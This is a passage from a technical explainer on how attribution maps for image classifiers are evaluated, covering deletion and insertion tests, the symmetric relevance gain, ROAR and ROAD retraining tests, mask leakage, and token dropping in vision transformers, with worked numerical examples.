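Picard and colleagues think insertion rankings are stable because every fill creates the same initial problem. The model starts with an image unlike anything in its training data, and the best map is the one that makes the image resemble that data again in the fewest steps. A map's ability to do this may be similar across fills, but it isn't quite the same as identifying what the model relied on in the original photograph. On a vision transformer, insertion rankings were somewhat less stable, and deletion rankings again depended heavily on the fill.

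*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion because its images stay closer to the original, and argues that each test suits a different kind of map. A map that picks out a small, sharp region does well on deletion because erasing that region quickly lowers the output. A more spread-out map does well on insertion because it also restores useful secondary details early. Moving to a finer grid improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does so well on insertion and its own method on deletion. The preference for deletion favors the paper's own method, but the argument for it is reasonable.

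### The same problem in a linear model

The unstable rankings might seem to be a peculiarity of deep networks, with their unpredictable responses to edges and textures. Picard and colleagues show that they can also arise in a linear model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

With a zero fill, erasing feature i lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. Erased features stay erased, so the earlier a feature is erased, the more points on the curve it lowers. Erasing features in decreasing order of wᵢxᵢ therefore minimizes the area under the curve.

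Several attribution methods produce exactly this order for a linear model. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives wᵢxᵢ. Integrated gradients and occlusion also rank features by wᵢxᵢ if their reference is zero. RISE gives half of wᵢxᵢ plus a constant shared by all features, so it produces the same order.

Picard and colleagues' second proposition concerns the fill that adds noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. This changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and they conclude that the best order starts with the largest weights. Both *saliency*, which here means the gradient itself, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, give this order.

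The proof seems to have a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, but a good deletion order should lower it. The earlier example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ with x = (0.9, 1.0), can be used to check this. The table shows the average output after zero, one and two features have been changed, with the area in brackets.

| Fill | Feature 1 first | Feature 2 first |
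|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.8, 1.0, 0 (1.20) | 2.8, 1.8, 0 (1.60) |
| Added noise | 2.8, 3.8, 4.3 (3.675) | 2.8, 3.3, 4.3 (3.425) |

Feature 1 has the larger weight, so saliency ranks it first. Adding noise in that order gives the larger area, and so the worse deletion score. In general, the best order starts with the smallest weights, including any negative ones, and saliency's order is the worst possible. The proposition would be correct if the noise were negative on average. If the noise averaged zero, every order would get the same score on average. The corollary for insertion has the same problem, because removing the noise from a positively weighted feature lowers the output.

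Even after the correction, the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ with a zero fill and only on wᵢ with added noise, so the same map can't be best for both in every case. However, the noise fills in Picard and colleagues' experiments replace the pixels instead of adding to them, so the second proposition doesn't apply to them. For a linear model, replacing a feature with uniform noise between 0 and 1 has the same effect on average as filling it with 0.5, so the best order depends on wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5).

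A change in the ranking is therefore not always an error. Wang and Wang point out that gradients measure how sensitive an output is to a feature, while other methods are meant to divide the output among the features. Both kinds of method can describe a linear model correctly. A test is fair to an explanation only if both are meant to measure the same thing, and what the test measures depends partly on the fill.

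### Combining the two orders

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, propose a score that should depend less on the fill. They erase each image twice, starting once with the most important regions and once with the least important. With a good map, the output should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second.

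Erasing the least important regions first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, provided that both use the same fill. For example, erasing the bottom three-quarters of the ranking gives the same image as restoring the top quarter. Picard and colleagues therefore treat the two tests as the same. Subtracting the deletion score in *RISE* from its insertion score would not give quite the same measure, because *RISE* uses a different fill for each test.

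Write D for the area when the most important regions go first, L for the area when the least important go first, and R for the average area over random orders. The map's advantage over a random order is R − D in the first run and L − R in the second. Blücher and colleagues add these to get the *symmetric relevance gain*:

SRG = (R − D) + (L − R) = L − D

In the invented example, D is 0.369 and R is 0.411. If erasing the least important regions first gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, L is 0.544. The two advantages are then R − D = 0.042 and L − R = 0.133, and the SRG is their sum, 0.175. A random order has an average SRG of zero with any fill.

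Blücher and colleagues argue that each order is informative only with certain fills. A harsh fill may quickly destroy the output in any order. If R is 0.1, no map can beat a random order by more than 0.1 on deletion, so good and bad maps get similar scores. If a gentle fill gives an R of 0.8, maps can differ much more on deletion, but erasing the least important regions first can improve on R by at most 0.2. Consistent with this, the measured differences between attribution methods grew with R when the most important regions were erased first (correlation 0.88) and shrank with R when the least important were erased first (correlation −0.92).

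In 2026, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* still cited R as the measure of a fill's reliability. Blücher and colleagues found that the choice of fill affected R more than the number of regions, their shape or the model did. The model still mattered, though. With mean-colour patches, one ResNet-50 lost confidence quickly, while another, trained with a more elaborate recipe, stayed confident in the right class even when much of the image was gone.

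The SRG was tested on 100 ImageNet images in 40 set-ups, one for each combination of two ResNet-50s, four numbers of regions and five fills. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, a colour from the image, pixels from a random training image, a classical inpainting algorithm and a diffusion model. Six attribution methods and a random order were ranked in each set-up.

The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. In one comparison of three methods on deletion, integrated gradients ranked first when the fill came from training images and last when it came from the diffusion model. The SRG produced only 7 different rankings, which disagreed only on the order of methods that were next to each other or near the bottom. Scores also varied less with the SRG. The variance of LRP's score across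 the set-ups was 0.0005 for the SRG, compared with 0.0110 for R − D and 0.0128 for L − R.

Within one set-up, subtracting R shifts every method's score by the same amount, so it can't explain the more consistent rankings. The improvement must come from combining the two orders. One likely reason is that some side effects of the fill cancel out. A map that scatters its top pixels across the image gets undeserved credit in D because of the extra edges. Its lowest-ranked pixels are likely to be scattered too, which lowers L and removes some of that credit.

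A method can still gain an advantage from using the same fill as the test. Blücher and colleagues calculated Shapley values with different fills and tested them with the classical inpainting algorithm. The SRG was 0.47 when the Shapley values used the same algorithm and 0.40 when they used the mean colour. LRP scored 0.35, so Shapley values came first with either fill. A similar match may have helped RISE, which dims pixels to zero to make its maps and was tested by setting pixels to zero.

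Picard and colleagues later tested the SRG with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, and the rankings still changed with the fill. They describe the SRG in one place as just as unstable as deletion and insertion, and say more cautiously in another that it does not entirely solve the problem. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more stability because they left out fills that remove a lot of information.

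That may be part of the reason, but both groups tested the dataset's mean colour, and the number of methods also matters. Six methods form 15 pairs that could swap places, while 12 form 66. Many of the swaps could be between methods with nearly equal scores. Picard and colleagues don't say how many distinct rankings they found, which would allow a comparison with the 7 out of 40, so the SRG may well be an improvement even though it still depends on the fill.

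*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the SRG to compare many ways of building attribution maps for three CNNs. It uses the SRG because rankings from either order alone change with the fill. It erases each image in 10 steps, filling the erased regions with that image's mean colour. Given Picard and colleagues' results, repeating such a comparison with a second fill would be a useful check.

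### Choosing settings to favour a method

Blücher and colleagues note that researchers often use pixel flipping to show that their new method is better than existing ones, and that they usually report only one set-up. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, investigated how far someone could exploit this. They considered 18 combinations of settings, all common in published work: three sizes for the group of pixels erased at each step, three fills (Gaussian noise, uniform noise and blur), and whether to normalise the attribution scores. They searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen method over its competitors.

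The methods were LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing the fill alone changed which method had the best deletion score. With uniform noise, saliency was best at 20.23 and LRP was worst at 25.19. With blur, LRP was best at 19.31 and saliency scored 22.96. Wickstrøm and colleagues left out the zero fill used for many photographs because it may have no effect on images with a black background.

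On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. Lower scores are better.

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. They are far above 1, so they seem to be sums over all the steps instead of averages, and erasing fewer pixels at a time would raise them even if the curve kept its shape. This also exaggerates some of the other results. When Wickstrøm and colleagues chose settings to improve LRP's score on MNIST without regard to the other methods, the score fell from 25.20 to 7.86, but part of that drop could come from using fewer steps.

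Some of the wins in the table are very narrow. Saliency and KernelSHAP differ by only about 2% in the last two rows, which might not be meaningful on 500 images. LRP's change in rank is harder to dismiss, since it goes from first place to a score about a third higher than the others.

The manipulation was less successful on ImageNet. Saliency had the best score at the starting point and after all three searches, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank to 74.21 against 74.66 in one of them. But the search looked for large differences in score, so it may have misssome changes in rank. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that LRP had a better average rank than saliency on ImageNet across all the settings, so LRP must have beaten saliency in at least one of them.

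This average, called the *Mean Resilience Rank*, is meant to prevent manipulation by requiring a method to do well across many settings to get a good rank, where 0 is best. Over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41, with large variation between settings. The average takes much more computation than a single test, and someone still has to decide which settings to include. It also gives every fill the same weight, even if the model responds much more erratically to some than to others.

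Wickstrøm and colleagues also consider ending the test early, for example as soon as the predicted class changes. This would avoid the later stages, where most of the image is fill and the model's response is least trustworthy. But the stopping point would be another setting that a researcher could choose to favour a method.

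## Removing pixels and retraining the model

Training new models on images that contain the fill can reduce missingness bias in deletion tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), with a test called ROAR (Remove And Retrain). ROAR erases the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest in every image of a dataset, trains a new model on the filled images and measures its accuracy.

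### How ROAR works

To score an attribution method, the experimenter:

1. trains a classifier on the original images;
2. makes an attribution map for every training and test image, and ranks each image's pixels from the highest score to the lowest;
3. replaces the top 10% of pixels in every image with the dataset's mean colour;
4. trains a new classifier with the same architecture on the filled training images, starting from random weights;
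5. measures the new classifier's accuracy on the filled test images;
6. repeats steps 3 to 5 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels erased.

As in a deletion test, a lower score is better.

Hooker and colleagues ran the test with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101. They trained five networks for each setting to measure how much accuracy varied by chance. They also ran a reversed test, Keep And Retrain, which keeps the top pixels and erases the rest. With 18 ways of ranking the pixels, the two tests together used 540 modified datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

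Their results for random erasure show why retraining matters. The network was right on 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs. Erasing a random 90% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. The remaining pixels still hold plenty of evidence, probably because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a scattered tenth of them forms a coarse copy of the photograph. The original network failed because it had never learned to use evidence in that form.

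### Most maps did no better than a random ranking

Hooker and colleagues tested three basic attribution methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, and *guided backpropagation*, which blocks negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. They also tried combining each method's scores across 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages the scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. They used two controls that don't depend on the model, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which gives high scores to edges.

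The table shows some of the results for ImageNet, as percentages of test images that the retrained networks classified correctly. Lower is better except in the last column, where higher is better because the top pixels stay.

| Ranking | Top 10% erased | Top 50% erased | Top 90% erased | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 65.79 |
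| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 | 53.38 |

Erasing the pixels that the basic methods rank highest usually lowered the retrained model's accuracy less than erasing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues write that this was true on all datasets and at all levels of erasure, but in their full results, guided backpropagation did slightly better than the random ranking on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were erased. Plain SmoothGrad mostly did no better than the basic methods, despite needing 15 times as many maps.

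Part of the poor result comes from ranking pixels from highest score to lowest, which puts strongly negative scores last. A pixel with a strongly negative gradient may matter a great deal, because brightening it would lower the output. When Hooker and colleagues removed the signs by squaring the scores of the basic methods, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future research, but noticed that these two methods tended to erase whole objects, while the others erased pixels scattered over the image.

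The last column suggests that this difference in shape affects the score. When only the top 10% of pixels remained, VarGrad's choice gave an accuracy of 53.38%, 10 points lower than a random choice. A connected tenth of a photograph shows one part in detail, while scattered pixels show the whole scene coarsely. Clumping therefore helps a method when the test erases its top pixels and hurts it when the test keeps them.

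Shape doesn't fully explain VarGrad's success, though. Retraining on only the tenth of pixels it ranked highest gave 53.38% accuracy, while retraining on the lowest tenth, left after erasing the other 90%, gave 10.41%. For integrated gradients, the figures were 70.38% and 68.20%. VarGrad seems much better than integrated gradients at separating the parts of an image that help a classifier from the parts that don't.

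### The retrained model is a different model

Hase and colleagues' point that a retrained network is a different model applies to ROAR, which uses the original model only to make the attribution maps. Shih and colleagues therefore see ROAR more as a sign of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes that the test concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that retraining tests don't directly assess the explanation of a given instance.

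An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to support retraining also illustrates the objection. They made artificial data with 16 features, using the formula

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where the class depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain the signal z. All 16 contain the shared noise η, which is much stronger than the signal, as well as some small independent noise ε. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then erased features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed the same until all 12 were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly recognised a bad ranking and that the test without retraining had not.

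But the formula implies that the original model did use those 12 features. It uses them to estimate the shared noise, which it subtracts to recover the signal. In a smaller version with two features, one is signal plus noise, the other is noise alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −5, the features are −4 and −5, and the output is 1. Setting the second feature to zero changes the output to −4, which gives the wrong class. In the 16-feature data, a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the four features that contain the signal, so it no longer needs the other 12. ROAR correctly shows that those 12 features carry no information about the class by themselves, but the original model still relied on them, as the test without retraining shows.

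Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, but argue that ROAR is still useful for comparing attribution methods with each other and with a random ranking. They also argue that if accuracy falls after a method's top-ranked pixels are removed, those pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible because both models have the same architecture and learn the same task, so both would probably rely on strong evidence that is hard to replace. However, the argument is still an inference about the original model, and it is little help in judging a map whose top pixels can be removed without any loss of accuracy.

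### Two features with the same evidence

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show huskies. Every husky photograph contains snow and a sled, and no other photograph contains either. Trees appear at random. The original model relies only on the snow. The table shows accuracy after hiding some of these features in every photograph, assuming that the fill reveals nothing.

| Hidden features | Original model | Retrained model |
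|---|---|---|
| Snow | 50% | 100% |
| Sled | 100% | 100% |
| Trees | 100% | 100% |
| Snow and sled | 50% | 50% |
| Snow and trees | 50% | 100% |

A correct map ranks the snow first. When the experimenter hides the snow and retrains, the new model uses the sled and still gets every photograph right, so the correct map gets the same ROAR score as one that ranks the trees first. At the next stage, the score depends on whether the map ranks the sled or the trees second, but the original model uses neither, so a correct map could rank either one second.

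Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the evidence is gone. They suggest testing many levels of erasure and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. In the example, such a drop would show that the snow and the sled carry the same evidence, but not which of them the original model used.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, conclude that a method that beats the random ranking in ROAR is faithful to some degree, and that otherwise the test is inconclusive. They work with text, where "The movie is great. I really liked it." remains clearly positive even with "great" masked.

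Their remedy, Recursive ROAR, makes new attribution maps after each round of retraining. In the husky example, the second model relies on the sled, so its maps rank the sled first and the experimenter hides it next. On the artificial data, with the weights of a linear model as the importance scores, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a dataset of medical records about diabetes, only the recursive version showed that ranking by gradient was better than ranking at random.

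Recursive ROAR can still miss redundant words, because Madsen and colleagues remove 10% of a text at a time instead of one word. It also moves even further from the original model, because each new set of maps explains a different retrained model. The final score therefore describes how well an attribution method works across the whole series. This is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show whether the first model relied on the snow.

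Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe a related weakness in ROAR. Suppose two images differ by 1 in their first pixel and by 2 in their second, and either pixel alone is enough to tell them apart. If one attribution map ranks the first pixel higher and another ranks the second higher, the retrained model still fails only once both pixels are removed, so ROAR gives both maps the same score. GOAR instead subtracts the attribution map from the image in gradually increasing amounts, uses a diffusion model to make the result look realistic, and retrains. This test is sensitive to differences that ROAR misses, but it again depends on a generator and on models other than the original.

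### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which the class is the side of the image where an object appears. A good map highlights the object, so the experimenter erases it. The hole is then on the side where the object was, and a retrained network can use its position to classify every image without seeing the object. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a very bad score. This is *mask leakage*, where the shape or position of the erased area carries information about the class.

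Rong and colleagues analyse the problem using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two equally likely classes, 1 bit is enough to identify the class, while with 0 bits a classifier can only guess at random. Mutual information limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier but doesn't determine it exactly. At half a bit, for example, that accuracy lies between 75% and about 89%.

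Write x' for the filled image, M for the mask and C for the class. Rong and colleagues split the information that the filled image gives about the class as follows:

I(x'; C) = I(C; x' | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x')

ROAR effectively measures the left side. The first term on the right, the *feature information*, is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second, the *mask information*, is what the mask reveals by itself. The last, which they call the *mitigator*, is what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the fill makes the mask obvious, the mask adds nothing more, so the mitigator is zero and all of the mask information leaks into the result.

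In the left-or-right task, the remaining background says nothing about the class. With a grey fill, the hole is visible. With an ideal fill, it blends in completely. The four quantities, in bits, are:

| | Grey fill | Ideal fill |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Information in the filled image | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

The mask itself contains the class in both cases, but the ideal fill keeps that information out of the image.

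Rong and colleagues tested how much masks reveal in practice on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to find the erased pixels in images with a mean-colour fill, and it made almost no mistakes. So the masks contained a lot of class information, and the fill made them easy to recover.

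The shape of the mask may also explain why the basic methods did worse than a random ranking in ROAR. A random mask carries no information about the class, but a mask from an attribution map can show the outline of the object or reflect the original model's answer. A network retrained on images masked this way can use that information to classify them, which makes the map look worse than the random ranking.

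Leakage has the opposite effect when the experimenter erases the least important pixels first, because a good map should then keep accuracy high. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with a mean-colour fill, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients did worst in its family when the most important pixels were erased first and best when the least important were. Its masks also revealed the class most clearly, which fits this explanation.

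### Hiding the mask with interpolation

A fill that blends in with its surroundings should reduce leakage. Rong and colleagues propose *noisy linear imputation*, which sets each erased pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones a weight of 1/12, so the weights add up to 1:

pixel = (sum of direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of diagonal neighbours)/12

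If a neighbour is also missing, its value is another unknown. The experimenter writes one equation for each erased pixel and solves them all together. Suppose two erased pixels, u and v, are side by side, and their known neighbours contribute 0.3 to u and 0.6 to v. Then

u = 0.3 + v/6 and v = 0.6 + u/6

which gives u ≈ 0.41 and v ≈ 0.67. Finally, the experimenter adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot erased pixels by checking whether they are exact averages. The result never uses the original values of the erased pixels, unlike a blur.

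The table shows how the fill affects accuracy when half the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image are erased, starting with those that the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranks as most important.

| Fill | Retrained network | Original network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 74.95% | 14.67% |
| Noisy linear | 67.52% | 45.63% |

Both fills keep the same original pixels. The retrained network does 7 points worse with interpolation, most likely because it can't extract information from the mask as easily. The original network does 31 points better with interpolation, presumably because the filled images look more like its training data.

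Rong and colleagues then compared how different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also tested a GAN fill.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
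| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With noisy linear imputation, retraining the network hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods. The test called ROAD (Remove And Debias) therefore skips retraining. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the original model rather than a retrained one, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

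Skipping retraining is easier to justify for ranking attribution methods than for measuring accuracy. In the example with half the pixels erased, the original and retrained networks still differed by 22 points in accuracy with the new fill. The ranking of the methods can stay the same even if every accuracy shifts.

Mask leakage also may not be the main reason the two orders of erasure disagree. Rong and colleagues found that the GAN hid the mask even better than interpolation did, but its rankings agreed less. They note that the GAN adds features, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produces artefacts when too many pixels are missing. Those problems could explain the lower agreement, in which case a good fill has to do more than hide the mask.

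The results were also weaker on Food-101, which has larger photographs. With retraining, agreement between the two orders of erasure rose from −0.26 when the fill was the mean colour to 0.26 when it was noisy linear imputation. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Agreement between the retrained and original networks remained high, at 0.81 in both orders. Rong and colleagues note that the attribution methods often had very similar scores on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

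Interpolation probably hides scattered pixels better than connected regions. Rong and colleagues tested how well a network could find the filled pixels, but they chose those pixels at random, so many still had original neighbours. If a whole bird is missing, interpolation fills the hole with a smooth blend of colours from its border. The result looks like a blurred patch, and its outline may still reveal the bird.

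### Blurring a map improves its score

The shape of the erased area can affect the result even without mask leakage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) saw an early sign of this in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, when they used ROAR on CIFAR-10 to compare their attribution method with others. GradCAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than theirs. The researchers suspected that the smoothness was helping, so they smoothed their own maps, and the difference largely disappeared.

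Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect directly, starting with two rankings that know nothing about any model. One erases random pixels, and the other erases a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, and obtained these accuracies:

| Fraction erased | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
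| Random pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| Random rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

By ROAR's standard, the random rectangle is a far better explanation than the random pixels, although neither explains anything. A retrained network can work around scattered gaps because neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information. A rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, leaving no nearby pixels that show what it looked like.

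In the original ROAR experiments, Hooker and colleagues erased scattered pixels in their random control, while VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to erase whole objects. Some of those methods' advantage over the random control may therefore come from erasing connected areas. A control that erased random rectangles would have shown how much.

Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. They used either a Gaussian filter or a maximum filter, which replaces each score with the highest one in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Neither filter looks at the image, the label or the model, so neither can add information about the model. In symbols,

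I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the original map, Ã is the filtered one, X is the image and Z stands for the model and the attribution method. This is a case of the *data processing inequality*, a theorem which says that processing a signal can't create information about its source.

If ROAR measured only how much a map reveals about the model, filtering the map should never improve the score. Song and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered versions of nine maps, including controls, on CUB-200, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels erased. The Gaussian filter improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The maximum filter improved them in 74 and 76. The results for GradCAM were mixed, probably because its maps are low-resolution and already smooth.

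These counts show only the direction of the changes, some of which were small. The 81 comparisons also aren't independent, since they reuse the same maps at three levels of erasure. The pattern is still very consistent and shows that ROAD's interpolation doesn't remove the advantage of smooth maps.

One possible defence is that blurring can make a noisy map more useful without adding information. If a map gives high scores to scattered points on a bird, smoothing may improve the ranking by filling in the rest of the bird. The data processing inequality limits how much information a map contains, but it doesn't guarantee that ranking the map's pixels uses that information well. An improvement after blurring could therefore be partly deserved. This defence doesn't work for the random rectangle, which contains no information.

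Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is the value of the first. The model is equally likely to rely on the first pixel or the second. The map is (2, 1) if the model relies on the first pixel and (1, 2) if it relies on the second, so it shows which pixel the model uses.

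The experimenter erases the higher-ranked pixel and retrains. If the model relied on the first pixel, the label is gone and accuracy falls to 50%. If it relied on the second, the label is still visible and accuracy is 100%. The average accuracy is 75%.

Replacing both scores with their sum and subtracting a small number ε, between 0 and 1, from the second always gives the map (3, 3 − ε), since 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 are both 3. The new map no longer shows which model it came from, but it always ranks the first pixel higher. The experimenter therefore always erases the label and the accuracy is always 50%, so the new map gets a better score than the original despite being uninformative.

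In this artificial case, a model that relied on the second pixel would do no better than guessing. The rule that changes the map also happens to favour the pixel that contains the label. Something similar could happen with real photographs, because people tend to put their subject near the centre. If a map ranked the middle of every image first, removing the top-ranked pixels would erase many of the objects, whichever model the map was meant to explain.

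Song and colleagues also compared the scores of different attribution methods with the *total variation* of their maps, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores and is low for a smooth map. A straight-line fit explained 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction erased. Smoothness may not cause all of the differences, since the smoother methods may also be better at finding important regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR scores.

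### What each test can certify

ROAR controls for the difference between the training and test images, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, still calls it one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness for that reason. But retraining only tests what information the filled images contain, not which evidence the original model used. If accuracy falls, the erased pixels held evidence that the new network couldn't recover from the rest of the image or from the mask. If accuracy stays high, enough evidence remains, possibly in a redundant feature or the outline of the erased region.

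ROAD and ordinary deletion tests can show that the original model's output changes when a particular fill replaces particular pixels. ROAD's fill disturbs the model less than the mean colour does, at least on CIFAR-10, so the change is easier to attribute to the lost content. But ROAD can't show that one attribution map is better than another if the two maps erase areas of very different shapes.

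For such comparisons, a better control than random pixels would be a mask with a similar shape but no connection to the image, such as the attribution map of a different photograph. The swapped map is as smooth and as likely to favour the centre, so a real map should get credit only for doing better than the swapped one. The experimenter would still have to check for mask leakage, since a map from another class could mislead a retrained network while the real map helps it.

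The retraining tests cannot show what a particular unit responds to. Retraining starts from new random weights, so the unit under test no longer exists, and the unit in the same position in the new network may respond to something else. To find out whether a unit detects dogs, an experimenter has to keep the original network and erase the dog in a way that network can handle. One option is to train the network to tolerate missing regions before studying its units.

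## Models that can accept a missing region

Training is not always necessary, because some networks can process an image with a region left out. A vision transformer can do this without modification, and a CNN can approximate this if the experimenter changes how each layer handles the missing region.

### Leaving out tokens

To erase part of an image, Jain and colleagues ran their vision transformers as follows:

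1. Cut the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turn each patch into a token.
2. Add a position code to each token, which records where the patch was.
3. Remove the tokens of the erased patches.
4. Run the self-attention layers on the remaining tokens and read off the class.

This is *token dropping*. The experimenter has to assign position codes before removing any tokens, because numbering the remaining tokens from 1 would give most patches the code for the wrong place. The tokens also have to be removed before the first attention layer, because every layer mixes information between them. After one layer, a token for a patch of grass already contains some information about the dog standing on it, so removing the dog's own token would not remove all the information about the dog.

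Objects rarely line up with the patches. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch is to be erased, which removes all of the object and some of its surroundings. A square of 32 by 32 pixels that fits the grid covers four patches. If the square is shifted 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically, it touches nine patches, so erasing its 1,024 pixels removes 2,304. Dropping only the patches that lie completely inside the object would leave its outline visible.

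Token dropping also either keeps a token or removes it entirely. Some methods search for the most important region by gradually adjusting a mask with values between 0 and 1, and Jain and colleagues could not use token dropping with one of these methods.

### Dropping a token is not neutral either

Self-attention updates a token with a weighted average over all the tokens. The network computes a score sᵢ for each token i and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

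wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose an image has only three tokens, and each contributes a single number, its value, to the average. The experimenter drops the dog.

| Token | Score | Value | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 8 | 0.665 | – |
| Grass | 1 | 2 | 0.245 | 0.731 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.269 |

The average falls from 5.90 to 1.73, a drop of 4.17, although the dog contributed 0.665 × 8 = 5.32 to the original average. The drop is smaller than the dog's contribution because removing the dog tripled the weights of the grass and the sky, raising their joint contribution from 0.58 to 1.73. Dropping a token therefore removes its content and also amplifies the remaining tokens. The amplification is greatest when the dropped token had received the most attention, and such tokens are often the ones an experimenter wants to test.

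Keeping the old weights would be no better, because they would add up to only 0.335 and the next layer would receive a much weaker signal than normal. A black patch causes a different problem because it produces a token, with its own score and value, that takes a share of the attention.

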